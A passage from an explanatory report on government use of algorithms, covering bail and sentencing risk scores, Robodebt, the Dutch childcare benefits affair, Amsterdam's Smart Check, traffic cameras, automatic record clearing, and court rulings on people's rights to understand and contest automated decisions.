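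### Virginia and Kentucky

Other studies compare decisions before and after a whole state adopts a tool. They cover more cases and longer periods than the trials, but it is harder to separate the tool's effect from other changes during the same period.

Virginia introduced risk scores in felony sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. These changes offset each other, so the state didn't imprison fewer people, and the study found no improvement in public safety. Judges also relied on the scores less over time.

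The judges tended to depart from the tool's recommendations by being more lenient towards young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it makes the tool more likely to recommend prison, but many judges see it as a reason for mercy. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, fewer people went to prison and slightly more reoffended, but young people's sentences became longer relative to everyone else's. Whether that would be fairer depends on whether a sentence should reflect future risk or blame, which can't be determined from the data.

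*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports a racial pattern that is harder to defend. Virginia judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. An audit of the score alone would miss this. Suppose a tool recommends leniency for 100 black and 100 white defendants, and judges refuse it to 20 of the black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The audit would show equal recommendations, even though judges refused leniency to black defendants twice as often.

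Kentucky began requiring risk scores in bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new crimes also rose.

Researchers disagree about whether risk scores widened racial gaps in Kentucky. Pruss cites the economist Alex Albright's earlier finding that judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants, so racial gaps in bail grew. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for differences between regions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that before the law changed, rural courts detained defendants about 8 percentage points more often than urban and suburban courts. Rural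 Kentucky is mostly white, so if rural judges had more room to become lenient, white defendants would gain more even if no judge treated anyone differently by race. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since Albright looked at the judge's first decision and Stevenson at who stayed in jail.

Albright later used Kentucky's reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Before June 2011, judges saw risk scores but received no recommendations. After that, they received a recommendation for leniency if the score was below a cut-off, according to the summary in Plausibly Exogenous's *Algorithmic Help* (2023). In borderline cases, the recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, although it gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that if a defendant commits a crime after being released,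 the judge can point to the recommendation and take less of the blame.

Reviews that combine many such studies are somewhat more positive, but the studies they draw on are often weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two of these reviews. In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where officials used a risk tool, and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. If 40% of defendants were incarcerated without the tool, about 30% would be with it. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low. In 2024, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that risk tools had widened racial or ethnic gaps, but they too found few good studies.

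### Which overrides help

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations reflect useful knowledge or mistakes. They used 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, which the court assigned to 62 judges almost at random.

The city's tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these people and detained 12% of those the tool would have released. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

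The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, much as in the New York bail simulation, because just counting crimes after each judge's releases would make lenient judges look bad. They estimated the tool's results from the outcomes of similar defendants whom other judges had released.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. But the remaining 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

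The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and had similar experience and politics, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was how they used facts that the tool left out. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after another released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race. The better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

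These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. Judges who talk to defendants and hear from lawyers might override risk scores more wisely. A court would also struggle to act on the finding by trusting only its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them.

### A tool that judges ignored

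A risk tool can fail without being misused if few judges consult it regularly. Pennsylvania spent a decade developing a sentencing tool, which its courts began using in July 2020. Of the 15 Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed, only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

Critics had warned for years that the tool would worsen racial bias, and the state's sentencing commission responded by removing the most disputed parts. The final version didn't show judges a risk score. If a defendant's risk was low or high, the words "Additional Information" appeared on a form to suggest that the judge order a background report. But judges already had firm habits about when to order these reports, and many found them unhelpful. Some didn't know where on the form to look. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check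 that the tool existed.

About half the judges also worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Yet most wanted more data, such as evidence on which sentences reduce reoffending. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in such tools than most judges. The commission's own analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

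### Does a human in the loop protect fairness?

An official can undermine fairness by deferring to a bad recommendation or by overriding good ones selectively. These studies contain more evidence of selective override, though critics of automated law often worry most about deference. Judges in Dane County went against the tool in a quarter of the cases where they saw it. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues report that judges in the Virginia county they studied detained four times as many people as the tool recommended. They also cite research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants and punished black and Latino ones.

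Judges do sometimes defer to risk scores, though they may do so more to avoid blame than because they trust computers. Albright's result fits this explanation. So does *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), which found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Missed hearings and new arrests barely changed.

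Most of the evidence against automation bias comes from American judges, who are used to making their own decisions and whom few people can overrule. A junior caseworker may find it harder to disagree with a program. Judges may also be more tempted to accept a ruling drafted by a language model than a risk score, because rejecting the draft means having to write another one.

Whether human judgment protects defendants depends partly on whether the judge or the tool is harsher. In Dane County, judges spared many people, particularly non-white people, the needless bail that the tool recommended. In Utah, the tool was more lenient than the judges, and when they overrode it, they mostly demanded money from people it recommended releasing. Human discretion can also reduce racial gaps. Pruss cites research on a Pennsylvania tool for screening reports of child neglect, which found that staff who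 looked at the whole case narrowed the gap between black and white children that the tool alone would have produced.

Green criticises laws that assume a human will catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. An agency can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a human will check it, and blame that human when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that its use is justified and that the proposed oversight works, and to let the public review the evidence.

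The bail studies support Green's doubts about untested oversight, although the 10% of judges who outperformed the tool show that good oversight is possible. His standard is practical, since Dane County tested its tool in much the way he recommends. The county found no harm, but also no gain in fairness that would justify the tool.

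## Benefits, debts, fines and criminal records handled automatically

A bail judge who sees a risk score still decides each case, but software that calculates government debts or fines can apply a rule to hundreds of thousands of people before any official opens a file. Australia and the Netherlands both did great harm this way. Amsterdam tried to build a system that avoided the same mistakes, but abandoned the attempt. Traffic cameras have helped some people and hurt others. Several American states now use software to clear old criminal records for people who never applied.

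### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme later known as Robodebt took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period, and compared the result with what they had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. For the other half she earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and claims a benefit. Under a simplified formula, the benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

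1. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year.
2. The program divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
3. On that income, her benefit should have been A$100 a fortnight.
4. She received A$550, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850.

She owes nothing. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit for the same half-year would owe the full A$5,850, and his tax record would look identical to hers. The record is therefore a reason to ask both about their income, but it can't show which one owes money. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

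The scheme made recipients resolve the discrepancy. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that anyone who failed to supply enough information ended up with a debt, which the government could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might have needed payslips from an employer that had since closed.

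The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Ministers had expected a wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through this scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as the Goulburn Post reported. In late 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, said no new legislation was necessary, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

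An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, which gave officials many later chances to notice the problem. The government removed the debts of people who won their appeals but kept using averaging against everyone else. Correcting the program once would have protected all of them. The Commission wanted the tribunal's replacement to publish important first-instance decisions on social security, so that a ruling for one person could help others with the same problem.

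Its 57 recommendations also included a legal framework for automated decisions, a body with power to audit them, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. Another was that the agency should generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. Pausing collection would have helped more than publishing the code, because the mistake in Robodebt was easy to understand and many people had already pointed it out.

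The government has since repaid money it took unlawfully and paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. The Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared, and the victims went back to court. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. That is an average of A$3,800 each before deducting the litigation funder's A$35 million and some smaller costs.

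Most people who repaid a false debt can receive a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence. Others can seek a larger sum by proving their losses, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, payments should begin before the end of 2026. The court expects the last individual claims to take until July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

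### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who work or study can get a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the state covered up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and 33.3% for rich ones. The state paid in advance, worked out the correct amount afterwards, and asked for any excess back.

The law didn't say what should happen to parents who could prove only some of their childcare payments. The tax office, which ran the scheme, decided they should repay the whole benefit. The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for these cases, accepted this "all-or-nothing" rule from 2011 until October 2019. Its own review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), mentions a parent who couldn't account for €190 and had to repay thousands.

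A hypothetical pair of families shows how this worked. Each spends €10,000 on childcare and can't prove the last €190.

| | Poor family | Rich family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit received | €9,600 | €3,330 |
| Debt under the all-or-nothing rule | €9,600 | €3,330 |
| Debt in proportion to the missing proof | €182 | €63 |

The poor family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake because it needed more help. Even if software had selected families for checks at random, this rule would have hurt poor families most.

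In 2013 the tax office added a model that gave each application a risk score. The model learned from earlier cases which applications were likely to contain errors, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reports that people without Dutch nationality received higher scores as a result. Payments stopped as soon as the model flagged a family. An official then reviewed the file without being able to see why the score was high, and asked the parents for more evidence. When parents asked what was missing, the office often didn't answer.

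Other rules made things worse. If officials labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, so the parent couldn't repay in instalments. The tax office also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue people who had done little wrong.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had also used records of second nationalities unlawfully. The office still held such records on 1.4 million people in 2018, although it should have deleted them in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority later fined the office €2.7 million, as DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports.

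The algorithm was only one cause of the affair, although people often call it an algorithm scandal. The harsh recovery rule was in force before the model existed. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection less discriminatory, but the selected families would still have faced ruinous debts over small errors. Amnesty International likewise describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

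The court, the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), accepted the rule for reasons that resemble the case for consistency. It says that a strict, uniform interpretation served equality and legal certainty. That interpretation also suited many of the first cases, including one in which parents could account for only €1,600 out of €60,000. But the court kept applying it as the errors got smaller. Parliament had decided against a clause allowing exceptions for hardship, and politicians were demanding tougher action on fraud. Judges in Rotterdam were already reducing debts in proportion to the error, and wrote to the court about it but got no reply. The court eventually adopted the same approach, and in 2021 it apologised for not doing so sooner.

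By then the affair had brought down the Dutch government. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to members of parliament, reports 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. After a full assessment, they receive an average of about €40,400 in basic compensation. The state had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation, including only €1.7 billion on basic compensation.

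Compensating the parents has required a large bureaucracy of its own. The agency responsible first ran a quick check on each parent who applied, which missed 14,805 people it later recognised as victims, a third of the total. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed nearly four out of five of those deadlines. There were still 8,703 open objections at the end of 2025. The government hopes to finish paying parents by the end of 2027, but claims are still arriving. Another 286 parents asked for additional damages in April and May 2026, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen.

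### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could check welfare applications for errors without repeating the childcare affair. Its staff already picked out suspicious applications and passed them to investigators. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group that examined the project, the city built a model called Smart Check to make that selection instead.

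The model used 15 facts about each applicant, which did not include nationality or gender. It drew on municipal records of details such as income, assets, family composition and earlier welfare claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. The city chose a type of model whose calculations people could inspect, consulted outside experts, and tested for bias before using it. Flagged applications went to an investigator, and a flag alone didn't stop a benefit.

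The tests immediately showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, and men more often than women, even though it had no data on either characteristic. Engineers removed most of the gap by giving some past cases more weight during training. The city then tried the model on new applications in 2023. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

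Amsterdam dropped the project. The investigation made it widely known in 2025, but *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives September 2023 as the end date.

One pilot can't establish that a fair welfare model is impossible. A correction that fits past cases may not fit new applicants, and the training data recorded what investigators had found among people whom staff already suspected. A city with data from random checks might do better. The safeguards also worked, since Amsterdam measured the bias before the model had decided many cases and then ended the pilot.

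Some critics objected more to the model's purpose than to its errors. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which advises the city, opposed the project from the start. Green would probably agree, since he wants agencies to choose a reform before they choose software.

In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination called on the government to stop all data-driven profiling, at least until it has safeguards. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, recommends random checks instead and says research has found them at least as effective (*Risk profiling by the government*, University of Amsterdam, 2026).

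Random checks won't always find as many errors as a model. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims contain errors and an agency can check 1,000. Random checks will find about 50 errors, while a model that picks claims with twice the usual error rate will find about 100. Ghebreab's stronger argument is that agencies haven't convincingly shown that their models work even this well. Random checks also spread the burden evenly and show how often each group makes mistakes, which is how researchers could test the American tax office's choice of whom to audit. An agency could keep these benefits in part by checking some claims at random and using a model for the rest. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission accepts a halt would significantly affect the agencies that rely on profiling.

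### Traffic cameras

A speed camera photographs every car that passes above a set speed, and the owner gets a ticket in the post. The driver's race doesn't affect whether the camera takes a photograph, whereas a police officer often knows the driver's race when deciding whether to write a ticket. But ticket records alone aren't enough to establish whether officers discriminate, because one group might drive faster than another.

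In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (*Science*, 2025), Pradhi Aggarwal and colleagues used phone location data to measure how fast 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida actually drove, then matched the drivers with police records. At the same speed, drivers from ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offences didn't explain the gap.

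This is strong evidence about police in Florida, but the study didn't test cameras. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (*PNAS*, 2024), Wenfei Xu and colleagues compared camera tickets with police stops in Chicago, using phone location data to estimate the racial makeup of drivers on each street. On streets where half the drivers were black, black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but made up about 70% of the people stopped by police.

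The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to infer drivers' race from their home neighbourhoods, and because police stop people for many reasons besides speeding, such as a broken light. But the gap between 54% and 70% is large, and it fits the Florida result. Camera enforcement is probably fairer to black drivers in Chicago than police stops are.

Yet Emily Hopkins and Melissa Sanchez reported for ProPublica in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly black and mostly Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at around twice the rate of those in mostly white areas between 2015 and 2019.

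These findings are compatible. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have a camera that 10,000 local drivers pass every month. The camera in the first, on a wide road built for fast traffic, catches 2% of them, and the camera in the second, on a narrow street, catches 1%. Both cameras treat every driver identically, but the first neighbourhood gets 200 tickets and the second gets 100. Hopkins and Sanchez found that road design mattered in Chicago, where the busiest cameras tended to be on wide roads. A city that wants fewer tickets in black neighbourhoods, and fewer crashes, could narrow those roads.

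Flat fines also take a larger share of income from poorer drivers. In Chicago, the fine for driving 11 mph or more over the limit is $100, which is a quarter of a week's income for someone who earns $400 a week and 5% for someone who earns $2,000. If the first driver can't pay on time, the fine doubles to $200, or half a week's income. Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun of the University of Illinois Chicago found in 2022 that late fees were much more common in poor areas, but also that the speed cameras reduced serious crashes. People in those areas therefore pay more but also get some of the safety benefit.

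A legislature can make camera fines fairer to poor drivers by tying the amount to income, without changing the cameras themselves. Finland sets fines for serious speeding according to the driver's income. California's law allowing six cities to try speed cameras starts fines at $50, cuts them by 80% for the poorest drivers and halves them for others on low incomes. San Francisco began issuing fines under this law in August 2025. Chicago has kept its flat fines, and its 2025 budget counted on money from up to 50 more cameras.

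### Clearing criminal records

Many American states let people with old convictions apply to have them sealed or set aside, so that most employers and landlords can't see them. In Michigan, J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of those eligible had their records cleared within five years of qualifying (*Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, 2020).

Most of the rest had never applied, and few had been turned down by a judge. Michigan required fingerprints, a certified copy of the conviction, a fee and usually a court hearing. Many people didn't know they were eligible, couldn't afford a lawyer, or wanted no further contact with the courts. The invented county had the same problem with its rent grants.

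"Clean Slate" laws let people have their criminal records cleared without applying. Software searches court and police databases for records that meet the legal conditions and marks them for clearing. Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 2018 and began automatic clearing a year later. About a dozen states have followed. When Michigan's system started in April 2023, the state estimated that it would clear at least one conviction for more than a million people and leave about 400,000 with no convictions on their public record. Michigan's system covers up to two felonies after ten years and up to four of the more serious misdemeanors after seven.

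It is less certain how much clearing records improves people's lives. Prescott and Starr found that within a year of having their records cleared, people's wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier earnings would have predicted. Only 7.1% were arrested again within five years. But these people had taken the trouble to apply, and some may have done so because they were about to look for a better job.

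Amanda Agan and colleagues studied larger legal changes, including automatic ones, in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024). They found no average improvement in employment. The main exception was work through gig platforms, which often check records but don't interview applicants. One explanation is that a record hurts job prospects most in the first few years, when people miss out on jobs and experience that they can't make up later. If so, states should clear records sooner. The study didn't measure whether people found it easier to rent a home.

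Automatic record clearing can also leave a racial gap in place. Alyssa Mooney, Alissa Skog and Amy Lerman found in 2022 that about one in five Californians with convictions qualified to have all of them cleared automatically, but the share was lower for black people than for white people. The gap came from the law rather than the software, because the legislature had excluded people with certain sentences and more serious records, which black Californians were more likely to have. The researchers estimated that two changes to the law would reduce the share of black men with a visible conviction from 22% to 9%.

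Employers lose information when states clear records, and some may rely on stereotypes instead. Agan and Starr sent thousands of fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York before and after a ban on asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers who had asked about records, white applicants got 7% more replies than similar black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it. The ban hid every record at the first stage of hiring, while Clean Slate laws hide only some old ones, so their effect may be much smaller. But the result is a reason to also measure how these laws affect people who never had a record.

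### What happens to people who do nothing

Five well-known cases are useful for seeing which features turn an error into a disaster. They can't show how often automation goes wrong, because scandals attract more attention than programs that work.

| | The rule | The data | Who has to prove the case | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Averaging had no legal basis | Income over a long period, when the law required fortnightly income | The recipient | The government claims a debt |
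| Dutch childcare benefit | Full repayment for small gaps in proof | Risk scores partly based on nationality | The parent | The parent must repay everything |
| Smart Check | Ordinary eligibility rules | Results of past investigations | The applicant, with an investigator checking | An investigator looks at the file if the model flags it |
| Chicago's cameras | A flat fine for speeding | Usually a clear photograph | The city, though the owner must show any exception | The fine doubles |
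| Clean Slate laws | Clears some old records and excludes others | Court files, some of them incomplete | The state | The state clears the record |

The main cause of harm differed between the three systems. Robodebt could have used the same poor data without much harm if officials had needed payslips before claiming a debt, because the tax record would then have led to a phone call instead. In the Dutch affair, better data would have helped less than a fairer recovery rule, because even parents correctly flagged for small errors faced enormous debts. Chicago's cameras have good data and a photograph as proof, so the remaining unfairness comes mostly from the fine and the roads.

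The burden of proof matters most when people don't reply. Suppose a program sends letters to 1,000 people, all of whom are in the right, and 300 never answer because they have moved, are ill or don't understand the letter. If silence creates a debt, 300 people lose money they don't owe. If silence means that nothing happens, nobody loses money, but people who are entitled to something may miss out. If the state acts in their favour without waiting for an answer, as under Clean Slate laws, all 1,000 benefit. The people who don't answer are often the ones who would be hurt most by a mistake, so the rule for handling silence affects equity as well as the number of errors.

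Governments can't always wait for people to reply before enforcing a debt or fine. Some people on benefits have been overpaid, and speeding fines would be useless if drivers could avoid them by ignoring them. But before demanding money, an agency can collect evidence about the particular person, as a speed camera does and Robodebt didn't. It can also limit the harm from mistakes, for example by pausing collection during a dispute.

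Programs that grant benefits or clear records by default can go wrong too. If software clears the wrong record because two people share a name and a birthday, an employer may never learn about a conviction that the law meant to keep visible. Paying people before checking their claims can also put them at risk. The Raad van State notes that the Dutch tax office at first paid childcare benefit with few checks, and began checking systematically only after 2009. Parents then received demands to repay several years of benefit at once, when they had already spent the money on childcare. Because the checks came late, some families owed tens of thousands of euros, a far greater burden than the inconvenience of an early check.

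## Whether people can understand, contest and accept a machine's decision

Dutch parents who asked what was missing from their childcare files often got no answer, so they couldn't correct even a simple mistake. To contest a decision, people have to know that software played a part, understand roughly how, and reach someone who can change the result. American and European courts differ on how much of this the law guarantees. Researchers have also used experiments to study whether people accept such decisions as fair.

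### Secret scores in two American courts

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

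Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his COMPAS score was accurate because Northpointe, the tool's maker, kept its weights secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

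This lets a defendant check the inputs but not the calculation. Suppose a program should add one point for each arrest but adds two because of a programming error. A man with 12 arrests gets 24 points instead of 12. Every answer on his report is correct, so he has no way to find the mistake.

The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that, among other things, the weights are secret, the score describes groups rather than individuals, and some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

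These limits are hard to enforce. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and an appeal court can't test that statement. If it was false, a secret calculation may have lengthened Loomis's time in prison. The warning also includes no guidance on how far a judge should discount a high score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about it.

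A federal judge in Texas took a stricter view of secret scores in a case about schoolteachers. Houston's school district used software from SAS to rate teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS wouldn't show its program to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

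The district also told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores. In a simplified example, three teachers' pupils improve by 4, 6 and 8 points, so the average is 6. If the third teacher's figure is corrected to 14, the average rises to 8 and the second teacher falls below it, although her own pupils' results haven't changed, so she would need everyone's data to check her score.

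In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers go forward with their claim that this denied them due process. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests that couldn't be rechecked because no samples were left. He didn't think SAS had to reveal its secrets, because the district could stop using secret scores for such decisions. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district settled that October. According to the teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as teachers had no independent way to test or challenge them.

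The teachers therefore got better protection for their jobs than Loomis got for his liberty. One reason is that their cases depended more on the score. Houston had made low scores a ground for ending a teacher's contract, while Loomis's judge also cited his record and the seriousness of the crime. But the ruling for the teachers was also narrow, since it concerned only whether they could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. The judge rejected their claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be constitutional, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

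### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. Such decisions are banned unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed.

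The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Another gap appears when one organisation calculates a score and another uses it. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. But lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, so they couldn't have explained hers either.

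The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

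Under the ruling, whether the law applies depends on how people use a score, not on who signs the letter. Suppose a welfare office buys a fraud score. If its staff stop payments to 980 of the 1,000 claimants with the highest scores, the office is clearly drawing strongly on the score. If they investigate and stop only 300 payments, it probably isn't. The Court didn't give a percentage, so it's unclear how it would treat 800. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that a score influenced decisions, since judges' decisions in Dane County mostly matched the risk tool's recommendations even when the judges hadn't seen them.

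Welfare agencies will often depend on Article 22's exception for decisions that a law authorises. The Court said that the law must include safeguards, such as steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also let people give their own view, challenge the decision and have a human intervene.

### One refused customer

An Austrian case shows how hard these rights can be to use. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what happened when she asked for an explanation.

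CK at least knew that an automated assessment was the reason. Someone told only that their application was unsuccessful has no reason to ask about an algorithm, and may never use the later rights.

Getting an explanation was much harder. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give her one. The company went to court, arguing that its methods were a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which didn't fit with the operator's refusal. When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the city of Vienna decided the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company owed her.

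In February 2025, the Court ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and gets 54, after losing 12 for moving house twice in two years. If the company tells her that she would have passed with only one move, she can check whether its records are right. That explanation is more useful to her than 40 pages of equations. But the company can choose which change to describe, and it might tell her instead that she would have passed if she were six years older, which may also be true but gives her nothing to correct.

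An explanation like this also doesn't prove that the program works as the company describes. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK would need the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't require that much. A company that says information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a better compromise than Wisconsin's, where even the justices couldn't find out how COMPAS worked. A European judge may still need an expert to understand the material, though.

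Suppose CK then asked for a human to review the decision. The phone operator's employee could see that her score was low but not why, while the credit agency's employee could find out why but doesn't decide who gets a phone. A useful reviewer needs the relevant facts, enough time and the power to change the result, but Article 22 guarantees only "human intervention". The bail studies show that a reviewer with all three can still make decisions worse.

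An appeal may also take too long to help. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna. The contract was worth €120 a year. Few people would go to court over that, but CK's persistence helped others because the ruling applies throughout the EU.

Even a prompt and honest explanation might not have helped the warehouse worker in the invented county. The county could tell her that she would have qualified if her three-month average had been just over $200 lower. That would explain the decision, but the program calculated her average correctly, so she needs an official who can set the averaging rule aside before her eviction hearing.

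### Newer rules in Britain, the EU and the courts

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can let software alone make significant decisions for most purposes. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so the rules still apply when an official clicks "accept" without thinking.

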